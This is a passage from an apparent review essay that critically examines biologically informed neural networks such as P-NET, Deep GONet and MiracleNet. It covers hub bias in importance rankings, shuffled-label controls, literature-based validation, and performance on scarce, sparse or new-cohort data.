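Averaging over many runs can't correct a bias that is the same in every run. Hubs cause such a bias because their many connections give them more information than other units, whatever the disease.

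Fortelny and Bock showed this with control inputs that all predicted the answer equally well. In one simulated network, unit B, which was connected to eight lower units, got a higher score than unit A, which was connected to two. In the T cell network, the receptor and a protein called ZAP70 got the highest possible scores with both real data and control inputs, because every path ended with them.

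Esser-Skala and Fortelny ran two such controls on P-NET, training 51 networks for each:

- **Equally informative inputs.** They gave every patient with metastatic cancer a mutation and extra copies in every gene, and gave the other patients no alterations at all. Any gene could then predict the answer perfectly, and the AUC was close to 1.
- **Shuffled labels.** They kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels "metastatic" and "primary" at random. The networks had nothing real to learn, and the AUC on test patients was about 0.5.

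In both controls, some units scored much higher than others, and largely the same units did so in every run. If importance scores reflected only the disease, they should have been roughly equal in the first control and random in the second.

With control inputs that were all equally informative, the top units scored far lower than with real data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny take this as a sign that those units' importance is real. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when any one of thousands of genes is enough to predict the outcome, the network can rely on each only slightly, and we'd expect the top scores to fall anyway. Further down the ranking, many units scored at least as high with the control inputs as with real data.

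The results with shuffled labels are more worrying for readers of the published ranking. Shuffled labels produced scores about as large as those from the real labels, including for some of the top units. Across all units, the scores from shuffled labels had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from real labels, compared with 0.25 for the equally informative inputs.

A unit's score was closely related to two properties of its position, reachability and betweenness. Reachability is the number of units and inputs with a path to the unit, counting the unit itself. In the toy network, it is 3 for sugar breakdown and 6 for energy production. Betweenness is based on how many of the shortest paths between other units pass through the unit. P-NET's designers had already reduced the scores of units with exceptionally many direct connections, but this doesn't account for longer paths, so a pathway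 with only two children can still be a hub if hundreds of genes feed those children.

### Subtracting the bias

Esser-Skala and Fortelny used the shuffled-label networks as a baseline:

corrected score = average score with real labels − average score with shuffled labels

Before subtracting, they adjusted the two sets of scores to have the same overall distribution. A positive difference means that a unit matters more than expected from its position. PathDeep's permutation test is based on the same idea.

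After the correction, P-NET's score for *AR*, the gene for the receptor that hormone-blocking drugs target, was still very high. The score for *MDM4*, which P-NET's designers had followed up in the laboratory, stayed positive. But *TP53*, one of the top genes in the original ranking, got a negative score. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that its high rank came from the network's biases, and note that *TP53* has so many functions that it is known to distort other analyses too.

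I would not read this as evidence that *TP53* is unimportant in prostate cancer.

 

Shuffling the labels does not change the genetic data, so a gene that is altered in many patients still gives the network more to fit, even though the labels are meaningless. The correction may therefore penalise *TP53* partly because it is mutated so often. The published method also seems to use one random set of labels for all 51 networks. If so, some of the baseline could come from chance patterns in that shuffle, and a new shuffle for each network would have been safer.

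To test the correction on other data, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer separately. The uncorrected scores were suspiciously similar, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47.

The lower correlations suggest that much of the original ranking would have looked the same for any cancer. This is better evidence than the individual genes, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny judged by what was already known about them. But lower correlations don't prove that the corrected rankings are right. Subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, which also lowers correlations. Some of the similarity may also have been real, since different cancers can spread by similar mechanisms.

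### How often researchers check their rankings

These checks were very rare in 2023. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biologically informed models and found only one, called BIOS, whose designers had trained it in replicate. Only DTox's designers had compared their interpretations with those of networks trained on shuffled labels. (PathDeep wasn't among the 25.)

Since then, more designers have begun to check whether their rankings are stable. Selby and colleagues describe DeepBINN, which compares pathway ranks across different starting weights, and Glettig and colleagues did something similar for P-NET's units in 2026. *From Black Box to Biological Insight* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further with AttentioFuse, a network with Reactome masks that predicts lung cancer stage. The method includes a label-permutation test and a stability score, which is the average correlation between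 the pathway rankings from five rounds of cross-validation.

A high stability score would be only modestly reassuring, because any two of the five rounds share three quarters of their training patients and a hub can rank highly in all five. AttentioFuse also calculates a pathway's importance by adding up the SHAP scores of its genes. In the toy network, gene 2 would count towards both sugar breakdown and fat breakdown, regardless of which unit carried its signal.

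Other new models still lack these checks. In *PPI-Net connects molecular protein interactions to functional processes in disease*, Higgins, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) combine a graph of protein interactions with a Reactome hierarchy adapted from P-NET. They present the model's recovery of known cancer biology, including signalling involving *TP53*, as a strength. Their methods describe cross-validation to measure accuracy but no shuffled-label control for the rankings, even though *TP53* is the gene whose score turned negative in P-NET.

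Checks are also rare in the wider field. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 59 studies that trained models, mostly without named units, to predict known subtypes. In 25 of them, the researchers reported that their results made biological sense, for example because the selected genes belonged to relevant pathways. Only two checked the selected biological features in outside data, and only one tested whether its explanations were stable, robust or faithful to the model.

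### Whether a match with the cancer literature counts as validation

Researchers usually defend a ranking by pointing out that its top terms fit what biologists know about the disease. Deep GONet's designers did this for breast cancer. They averaged the importance scores over the breast cancer samples, took the top five terms in each of the six hidden layers, and looked for connections to cancer in published research. They discuss 13 of the 30 terms, including these:

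| GO term | Suggested connection to cancer |
|---|---|
| Response to histamine | The immune system reacts to cancer |
| Intracellular signal transduction | Overactive signalling can make abnormal cells multiply |
| Transmembrane transport | Tumour cells have altered membranes |
| Regulation of cellular process | Cellular processes may be deregulated |

Some of these connections are very loose. *Regulation of cellular process* covers so much of what a cell does that it would fit any disease. The cancer literature is so large that a determined reader could probably connect most GO terms to cancer. To show that the matches mean something, the team would have had to search just as hard for connections to low-ranked terms, preferably without knowing how each term ranked.

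A mismatch with known biology hardly counts against the model. Deep GONet's designers argue that a term with no obvious relation to cancer may have an indirect or undiscovered one. They say a mostly incoherent list should raise doubts, but not how many mismatches that would take.

They also report that fewer than 1% of the non-cancer samples scored higher than one breast cancer patient on that patient's top terms. This is a weak control because the method nearly guarantees it. The scores divide up the network's output, which is positive for samples it labels as cancer and negative for the others.

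The team had trained ten networks with the same penalty but interpreted only one. An easier check would have been to count how many of the 30 terms reappeared in the other nine.

A match with known biology can be misleading. Fortelny and Bock shuffled the links in their T cell network and checked whether known regulators of T cell signalling still ranked highly. Before correction for hubs, these regulators ranked about as highly as in the real network, even when the shuffled networks had trained on control inputs that contained no information about T cells. After correction, the real network was among those that ranked the regulators highest. Caranzano and colleagues also found known disease genes near the top in randomly wired networks.

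One reason is that the databases and the literature aren't independent. Genes that biologists have studied far more than others have both more annotations and more papers about them. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, which discusses graph networks for drug discovery, points out that no attribution method can determine from the graph alone whether a result reflects biology or what researchers have chosen to publish. For example, a famous cancer gene may rank highly because it is a hub in the graph, but it may have so many recorded connections because it has been studied so much.

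A more direct test is to remove the genes that match the literature and see whether the predictions get worse. The ADHD study did this with seven candidate genes from earlier research, removing them one at a time. No removal reliably lowered the AUC, so the model evidently didn't depend on any single one of these genes.

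## When the constraint helps on scarce, sparse or new data

Even if a network's rankings are unreliable, its wiring may be worth having for the predictions alone. The case is strongest for small datasets.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error on new samples into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average over many possible training sets, for example because the model can't represent the true relationship. Variance is the error that comes from the particular training set, since training on other patients would have given different weights. Noise is the error that no model could avoid.

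A mask reduces variance by deleting connections, which leaves fewer weights to estimate, but it adds bias if it deletes a connection that matters. More samples reduce variance but not this bias, so masking looks most useful when data are scarce.

Linear regression gives a simple illustration. With p weights, n samples and a noise variance of 1, having to estimate the weights adds roughly p/n to the error. Suppose a dense model has 200 weights. A biological mask keeps 20 of them and loses signal worth 0.1, while a random mask also keeps 20 but loses signal worth 0.5. With these made-up numbers, the added error is:

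| Samples | Dense (200/n) | Biological mask (0.1 + 20/n) | Random mask (0.5 + 20/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 1,800 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The biological mask beats the dense model only below 1,800 samples, but it beats the random mask by 0.4 at every size. So when a network's lead over a dense one is largest in small samples, as P-NET's was, this suggests that it benefited from having fewer weights rather than from the biology.

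These formulas describe real networks only loosely, because weight penalties, dropout and early stopping also reduce the variance of dense networks. This may be why GraphGONet did no better than a dense network even when both had very few training samples.

Too strong a constraint can make a network more consistent but worse at prediction. Da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, trained 2,560 pathway-based autoencoders on breast cancer data with different amounts of dropout. As dropout increased, the pathway scores from separate runs agreed better but predicted cancer subtype and survival less well. Both changes were most marked once the dropout rate passed 70%.

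### How much data P-NET needs

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, tested P-NET on artificial data, so they knew which genes carried a signal. Each dataset had 100 genes and two classes of equal size, with either 1,000 or 10,000 samples in total. The team varied the strength of two kinds of signal:

- A linear signal is a difference in a gene's average value. Twenty genes had a higher average in class 1, by an odds ratio of 1 (no difference) to 10. For a mutation that 10% of class 0 has, an odds ratio of 2 means that 18% of class 1 has it, and an odds ratio of 10 means 53%.
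- A non-linear signal is a difference in which genes vary together. Each class had its own group of 20 correlated genes, with a correlation σ between 0 and 0.8. If two genes tend to be high or low together in one class but are unrelated in the other, neither gene predicts the class by itself, but the combination does.

Ten genes had both kinds of signal. The team generated yes-or-no data, like mutations, and continuous data, like gene expression, and trained ten networks for each combination of settings.

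P-NET could learn from a purely non-linear signal, but only with a lot of data. With 10,000 samples of continuous data and no linear signal, raising σ from 0 to 0.8 increased the AUPRC from 0.50, which is chance here, to 0.88. With 1,000 samples, a higher σ made no difference except on continuous data with an odds ratio of 2.

The original prostate cancer study had 1,013 patients, which these simulations suggest is usually too few for the network to detect combinations of genes. Detecting such combinations is one of the main reasons to use a neural network instead of a linear model. However, Miller and colleagues used the settings that P-NET's designers had chosen for the real data, and other settings might need fewer samples.

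P-NET also found fewer non-linear signals when the data contained linear ones, which are easier to learn. In the continuous data with 10,000 samples and σ = 0.5, its top-ranked genes included 80% of those with only a non-linear signal when there was no linear signal, but only 60% when the linear signal had an odds ratio of 10. A gene can therefore be missing from the top of a ranking even when the network had enough data to detect it.

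These simulations show how much data P-NET needs, but not whether its wiring reduces that amount, because the team didn't train a dense or randomly wired network on the same data. They also don't say they chose the correlated genes from shared pathways, so Reactome's wiring may not have been able to help.

### Rare mutations

Mutation data are often both scarce (few samples) and sparse (mostly zeros). To study sparsity, Miller and colleagues took the real tumour mutations of 943 prostate cancer patients and randomly split the patients into two classes. They then changed the entries for one gene, *AR*, so that mutations in it were more common in class 1 than in class 0. They varied the odds ratio from 1 to 30 and the mutation's frequency in class 0 from 0.1% to 50%, and kept either 10 or 100 genes.

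P-NET and a random forest performed similarly in most settings. Both did best when 5–20% of class 0 had the mutation, and P-NET did better than the forest when the mutation was rarer. At 0.1%, neither could detect even the strongest signal. This reflects the rarity of the mutation more than a weakness in either method. An odds ratio of 30 raises the frequency from 0.1% in class 0 to only 2.9% in class 1, so about 14 of the 943 patients would have the mutation, and *AR* would not help classify the rest.

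Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked *AR* first. But even when the odds ratio was 1, so the gene carried no signal, *AR* rose in the ranking as its mutations became more common. The importance scores in those runs were close to zero, so the ranks meant little. Still, the rise fits the suspicion that P-NET ranked *TP53* highly partly because so many tumours have mutations in it.

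The team then returned to P-NET's original task, telling primary from metastatic tumours, with the same 943 patients. They used both somatic alterations, which arise in the tumour, and germline variants, which are inherited and present in every cell. The germline data covered harmful variants in 824 genes with a known or suspected role in cancer, and the average patient had fewer than one such variant.

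With the somatic data, P-NET's average AUPRC was at least 0.89 and the random forest's was at most 0.86. Adding the germline data improved neither model. With only germline data, the random forest outperformed P-NET for every selection of variants the team tried.

P-NET failed to fit the germline data. Its AUPRC was at most 0.5 even on the patients it had trained on, compared with at least 0.8 for the forest. Overfitting therefore can't explain its poor result, and reducing variance would not improve the fit.

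This seems to contradict the simulation, in which P-NET performed better with rare mutations. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because they made only *AR* rare in the simulation, whereas every gene in the germline data has very few variants. Ancestry may also explain part of the difference. Both models received ten numbers describing each patient's genetic ancestry, and patients without any harmful variant differ only in those numbers. The forest probably could not have fit its training data so well without them, so its lead may not come from the variants.

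The germline data did change the ranking of *BRCA2*, a gene in which inherited mutations are known to contribute to metastatic prostate cancer. P-NET ranked it 388th of 4,854 genes with somatic data alone and 78th with both kinds of data. Miller and colleagues conclude that adding data can improve a network's interpretation even when its predictions stay the same.

That is plausible, but *BRCA2* is only one gene, and the team already knew it was important. Only the 824 selected genes could gain a germline input, and the extra input might have raised many of them regardless of their role in the disease. A control with shuffled labels would have shown how large a rise to expect by chance. *BRCA2* ranked first when P-NET used only rare germline variants that disable a gene, but the network then predicted poorly. The team's simulations suggest that ranks mean little when predictions are near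 chance.

### Small cohorts

P-NET's real data come from about a thousand patients, and many clinical studies are much smaller. In *MiracleNet*, Jakhmola, Selby and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how long lung cancer patients survive without a relapse after surgery. Their network takes in microRNA levels from a blood sample taken before surgery, along with the patient's age. It has masked layers for the microRNAs' target genes and for Reactome pathways.

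In one dataset, the team measured microRNAs inside vesicles, tiny particles that cells release into the blood. It has 163 patients, 42 of whom relapsed or died. These are the average results over ten random splits, with standard deviations:

| Model | Concordance index |
|---|---|
| Linear Cox model with a penalty on its weights | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| MiracleNet | 0.56 ± 0.13 |
| Dense network | 0.52 ± 0.09 |
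| Sparse network without biological wiring | 0.50 ± 0.09 |

The biological network did best of the three neural networks. But each test set had only about 33 patients, eight or nine of whom relapsed or died, so the differences between the networks could easily be due to chance. The team also measured microRNAs that circulate freely in the blood, in 169 patients, and on these data the biological network did no better than the other sparse network. In a stricter evaluation, which kept the test patients out of every choice of settings, MiracleNet scored 0.546 on the vesicle data and slightly below chance, at 0.485, on the free microRNAs.

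The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. It may also be that, as Jakhmola and colleagues suggest, pathway knowledge is more useful for vesicles because they contain more signal from the tumour.

I find the linear model's lead more informative. If variance is the main problem, a penalized linear model is a natural solution because it is simpler than any of the networks. Researchers who compare a masked network only with a dense one may leave out its strongest competitor. The linear model has no pathway units, but a pathway ranking from a network that barely beats chance is of little use.

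Masked networks have done better against linear models in plant breeding. For their maize network, which they trained on only about 139 lines, Kontolati and colleagues built the mask in two steps:

1. Choose the genes whose measured expression best predicts flowering time, about 1,000 for each trait.
2. Find the DNA markers that are statistically associated with each gene's expression, and connect only those markers to the gene.

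Each gene has a small dense subnetwork with 128 hidden neurons instead of a single unit. Breeders need expression data only to build the mask, and can then predict flowering time from DNA alone. Across all comparisons, the network outperformed the linear method GBLUP with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, although the comparisons reuse the same plants and so aren't independent. GBLUP also had no access to the expression data, so part of the network's lead may come from that extra information rather than from having fewer connections.

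The team also varied how many genes the mask kept. These are the average rank correlations between predicted and actual flowering time in Michigan:

| Genes kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1,541–2,251 | 0.652 |
| 848–1,271 | 0.663 |
| 467–696 | 0.656 |
| 132–301 | 0.633 |
| 50–131 | 0.596 |

The top three rows are too close to tell apart, but accuracy clearly fell when the mask kept fewer than about 130 genes. Below that number, the bias from missing genes seems to have outweighed any reduction in variance.

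Their simulated plants show the expected pattern more clearly. Each plant had 1,600 genes, and the training sets ranged from 500 to 20,000 plants. With fewer plants than genes, the network wired according to the true pathways had a lower error than both a dense network and ridge regression, a linear method. With more plants, the dense network caught up but never gained a clear lead, which makes sense because correct wiring adds little or no bias. Ridge regression couldn't represent the non-linear pathways however much data it had.

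Neither experiment included random wiring. *Prior knowledge informs graph neural networks to improve phenotype prediction from proteomics* included it as a comparison for a graph network that uses GO's molecular function branch to predict HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, from protein levels. Cutting the training set to 11,715 and then 5,858 people reduced the network's accuracy, but at both sizes it still did better than a version with permuted links. This suggests that the biology itself helps, though even the smallest training set was far larger than most clinical studies.

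### Errors in the database

A false connection in the database mainly adds variance, because it gives the network an unnecessary weight to estimate, though training can shrink that weight. A missing connection adds bias, because training can't restore a connection that a hard mask has removed.

Nordenstorm and colleagues measured how well training removes false connections from LEMBAS, their model of signalling inside cells. Their measure, the relative residual area, compares the areas above two cumulative curves of weight sizes. The area above such a curve equals the average size of the weights, so the measure amounts to

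relative residual area = average size of false weights ÷ average size of original weights

A value of 0 means training removed the false connections completely, and 1 means it treated both kinds alike. By this measure, the two kinds of weight started out similar and gradually separated during training. A stronger penalty on large weights generally widened the gap.

A biologist can't use this measure to identify which connections are false. The team found no cut-off below which they could safely delete weights in every dataset, and the measure would also give a good score if training had shrunk the weights of many real connections. In the simulated data, networks with lower values tended to have weights closer to the true ones, but the correlation was only −0.38.

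Nordenstorm and colleagues argue that designers can include uncertain interactions and let training weaken the wrong ones. That is reasonable for LEMBAS, but it may not work for a GO hierarchy. In LEMBAS, a connection means that one molecule activates or inhibits another, and signals pass around loops of molecules until their activities settle. The network must reproduce the activity of many transcription factors at once, which limits how it can use a false connection. A GO link only means that one term is a type or part of another, and Deep GONet learns from the diagnosis alone. If a database assigns a gene to the wrong term, but the gene helps to predict cancer, training is likely to keep the connection.

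How much a database can help also depends on how much biologists know about the disease. *BioExPL*, the method in *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation*, adds a term to the training loss that encourages the network's internal representations to reflect known disease genes, rather than masking connections. In tests on several cancers, it improved survival predictions substantially when many such genes were available, but only modestly when few were. The method would therefore help least with poorly understood diseases, where researchers most need new leads.

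### New cohorts and populations

Held-out patients from the same dataset usually come from the same hospitals and laboratories as the training patients. A new cohort may differ in its equipment, its mix of patients and even the relationship between genes and disease. Low variance doesn't protect a network against such changes. Designers hope that biological wiring will, because pathways should work similarly everywhere while measurement errors differ. But a masked network can still learn measurement errors through the genes it includes. P-NET's weak results on new prostate cancer cohorts and BioVNN's insignificant lead over dense networks on later cell lines also offer little support for this hope.

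Da Costa Avelar, Wu and Tsoka (2023), in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge in Deep Learning Models via Pathway Activity Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on 1,217 breast cancer samples from TCGA and tested it on 1,756 from METABRIC. This is a demanding test because TCGA used RNA sequencing and METABRIC used microarrays. The autoencoder has a small separate encoder for each of 186 KEGG pathways, which reduces the pathway's genes to one score. A further layer compresses these scores, and a simple classifier uses the result to predict which of five molecular subtypes a tumour belongs to.

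On METABRIC, the pathway version had a median AUC of 0.914 and a median accuracy of 0.692, compared with 0.858 and 0.625 for a dense autoencoder. Both gaps are large for this field, and the difference in accuracy amounts to nearly 120 more tumours classified correctly.

The pathway structure may not explain all of the improvement. The pathway encoders received only genes that belong to a KEGG pathway, whereas the dense encoder received every gene. Leaving out the other genes might have been enough to help, as it seems to have been in PR-NET, and the team didn't test a dense encoder with the same genes or a version with random gene sets. The task is also unusually well suited to a change of cohort, because the subtypes are defined by gene expression and the relationship between input and answer should be nearly the same in both collections. Survival predictions would probably transfer less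 well, since survival also depends on treatment and many other factors.

In a later multi-omics study, the team found that the pathways most informative about each subtype in TCGA also ranked in the top 19 of 186 in METABRIC. They then combined gene expression with five other kinds of molecular data, which improved predictions within TCGA. They couldn't test the combined models on METABRIC because it lacks several of those measurements.

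Kontolati and colleagues left one maize population at a time out of training and then predicted its flowering times. The network still predicted well for the three main groups that breeders use in temperate climates, but it did worse on sweet corn and tropical maize, which are genetically more distant and regulate their genes differently. The team thinks the network had fitted too closely to pathway patterns in the larger groups, and that its fixed wiring left it little room to adjust.
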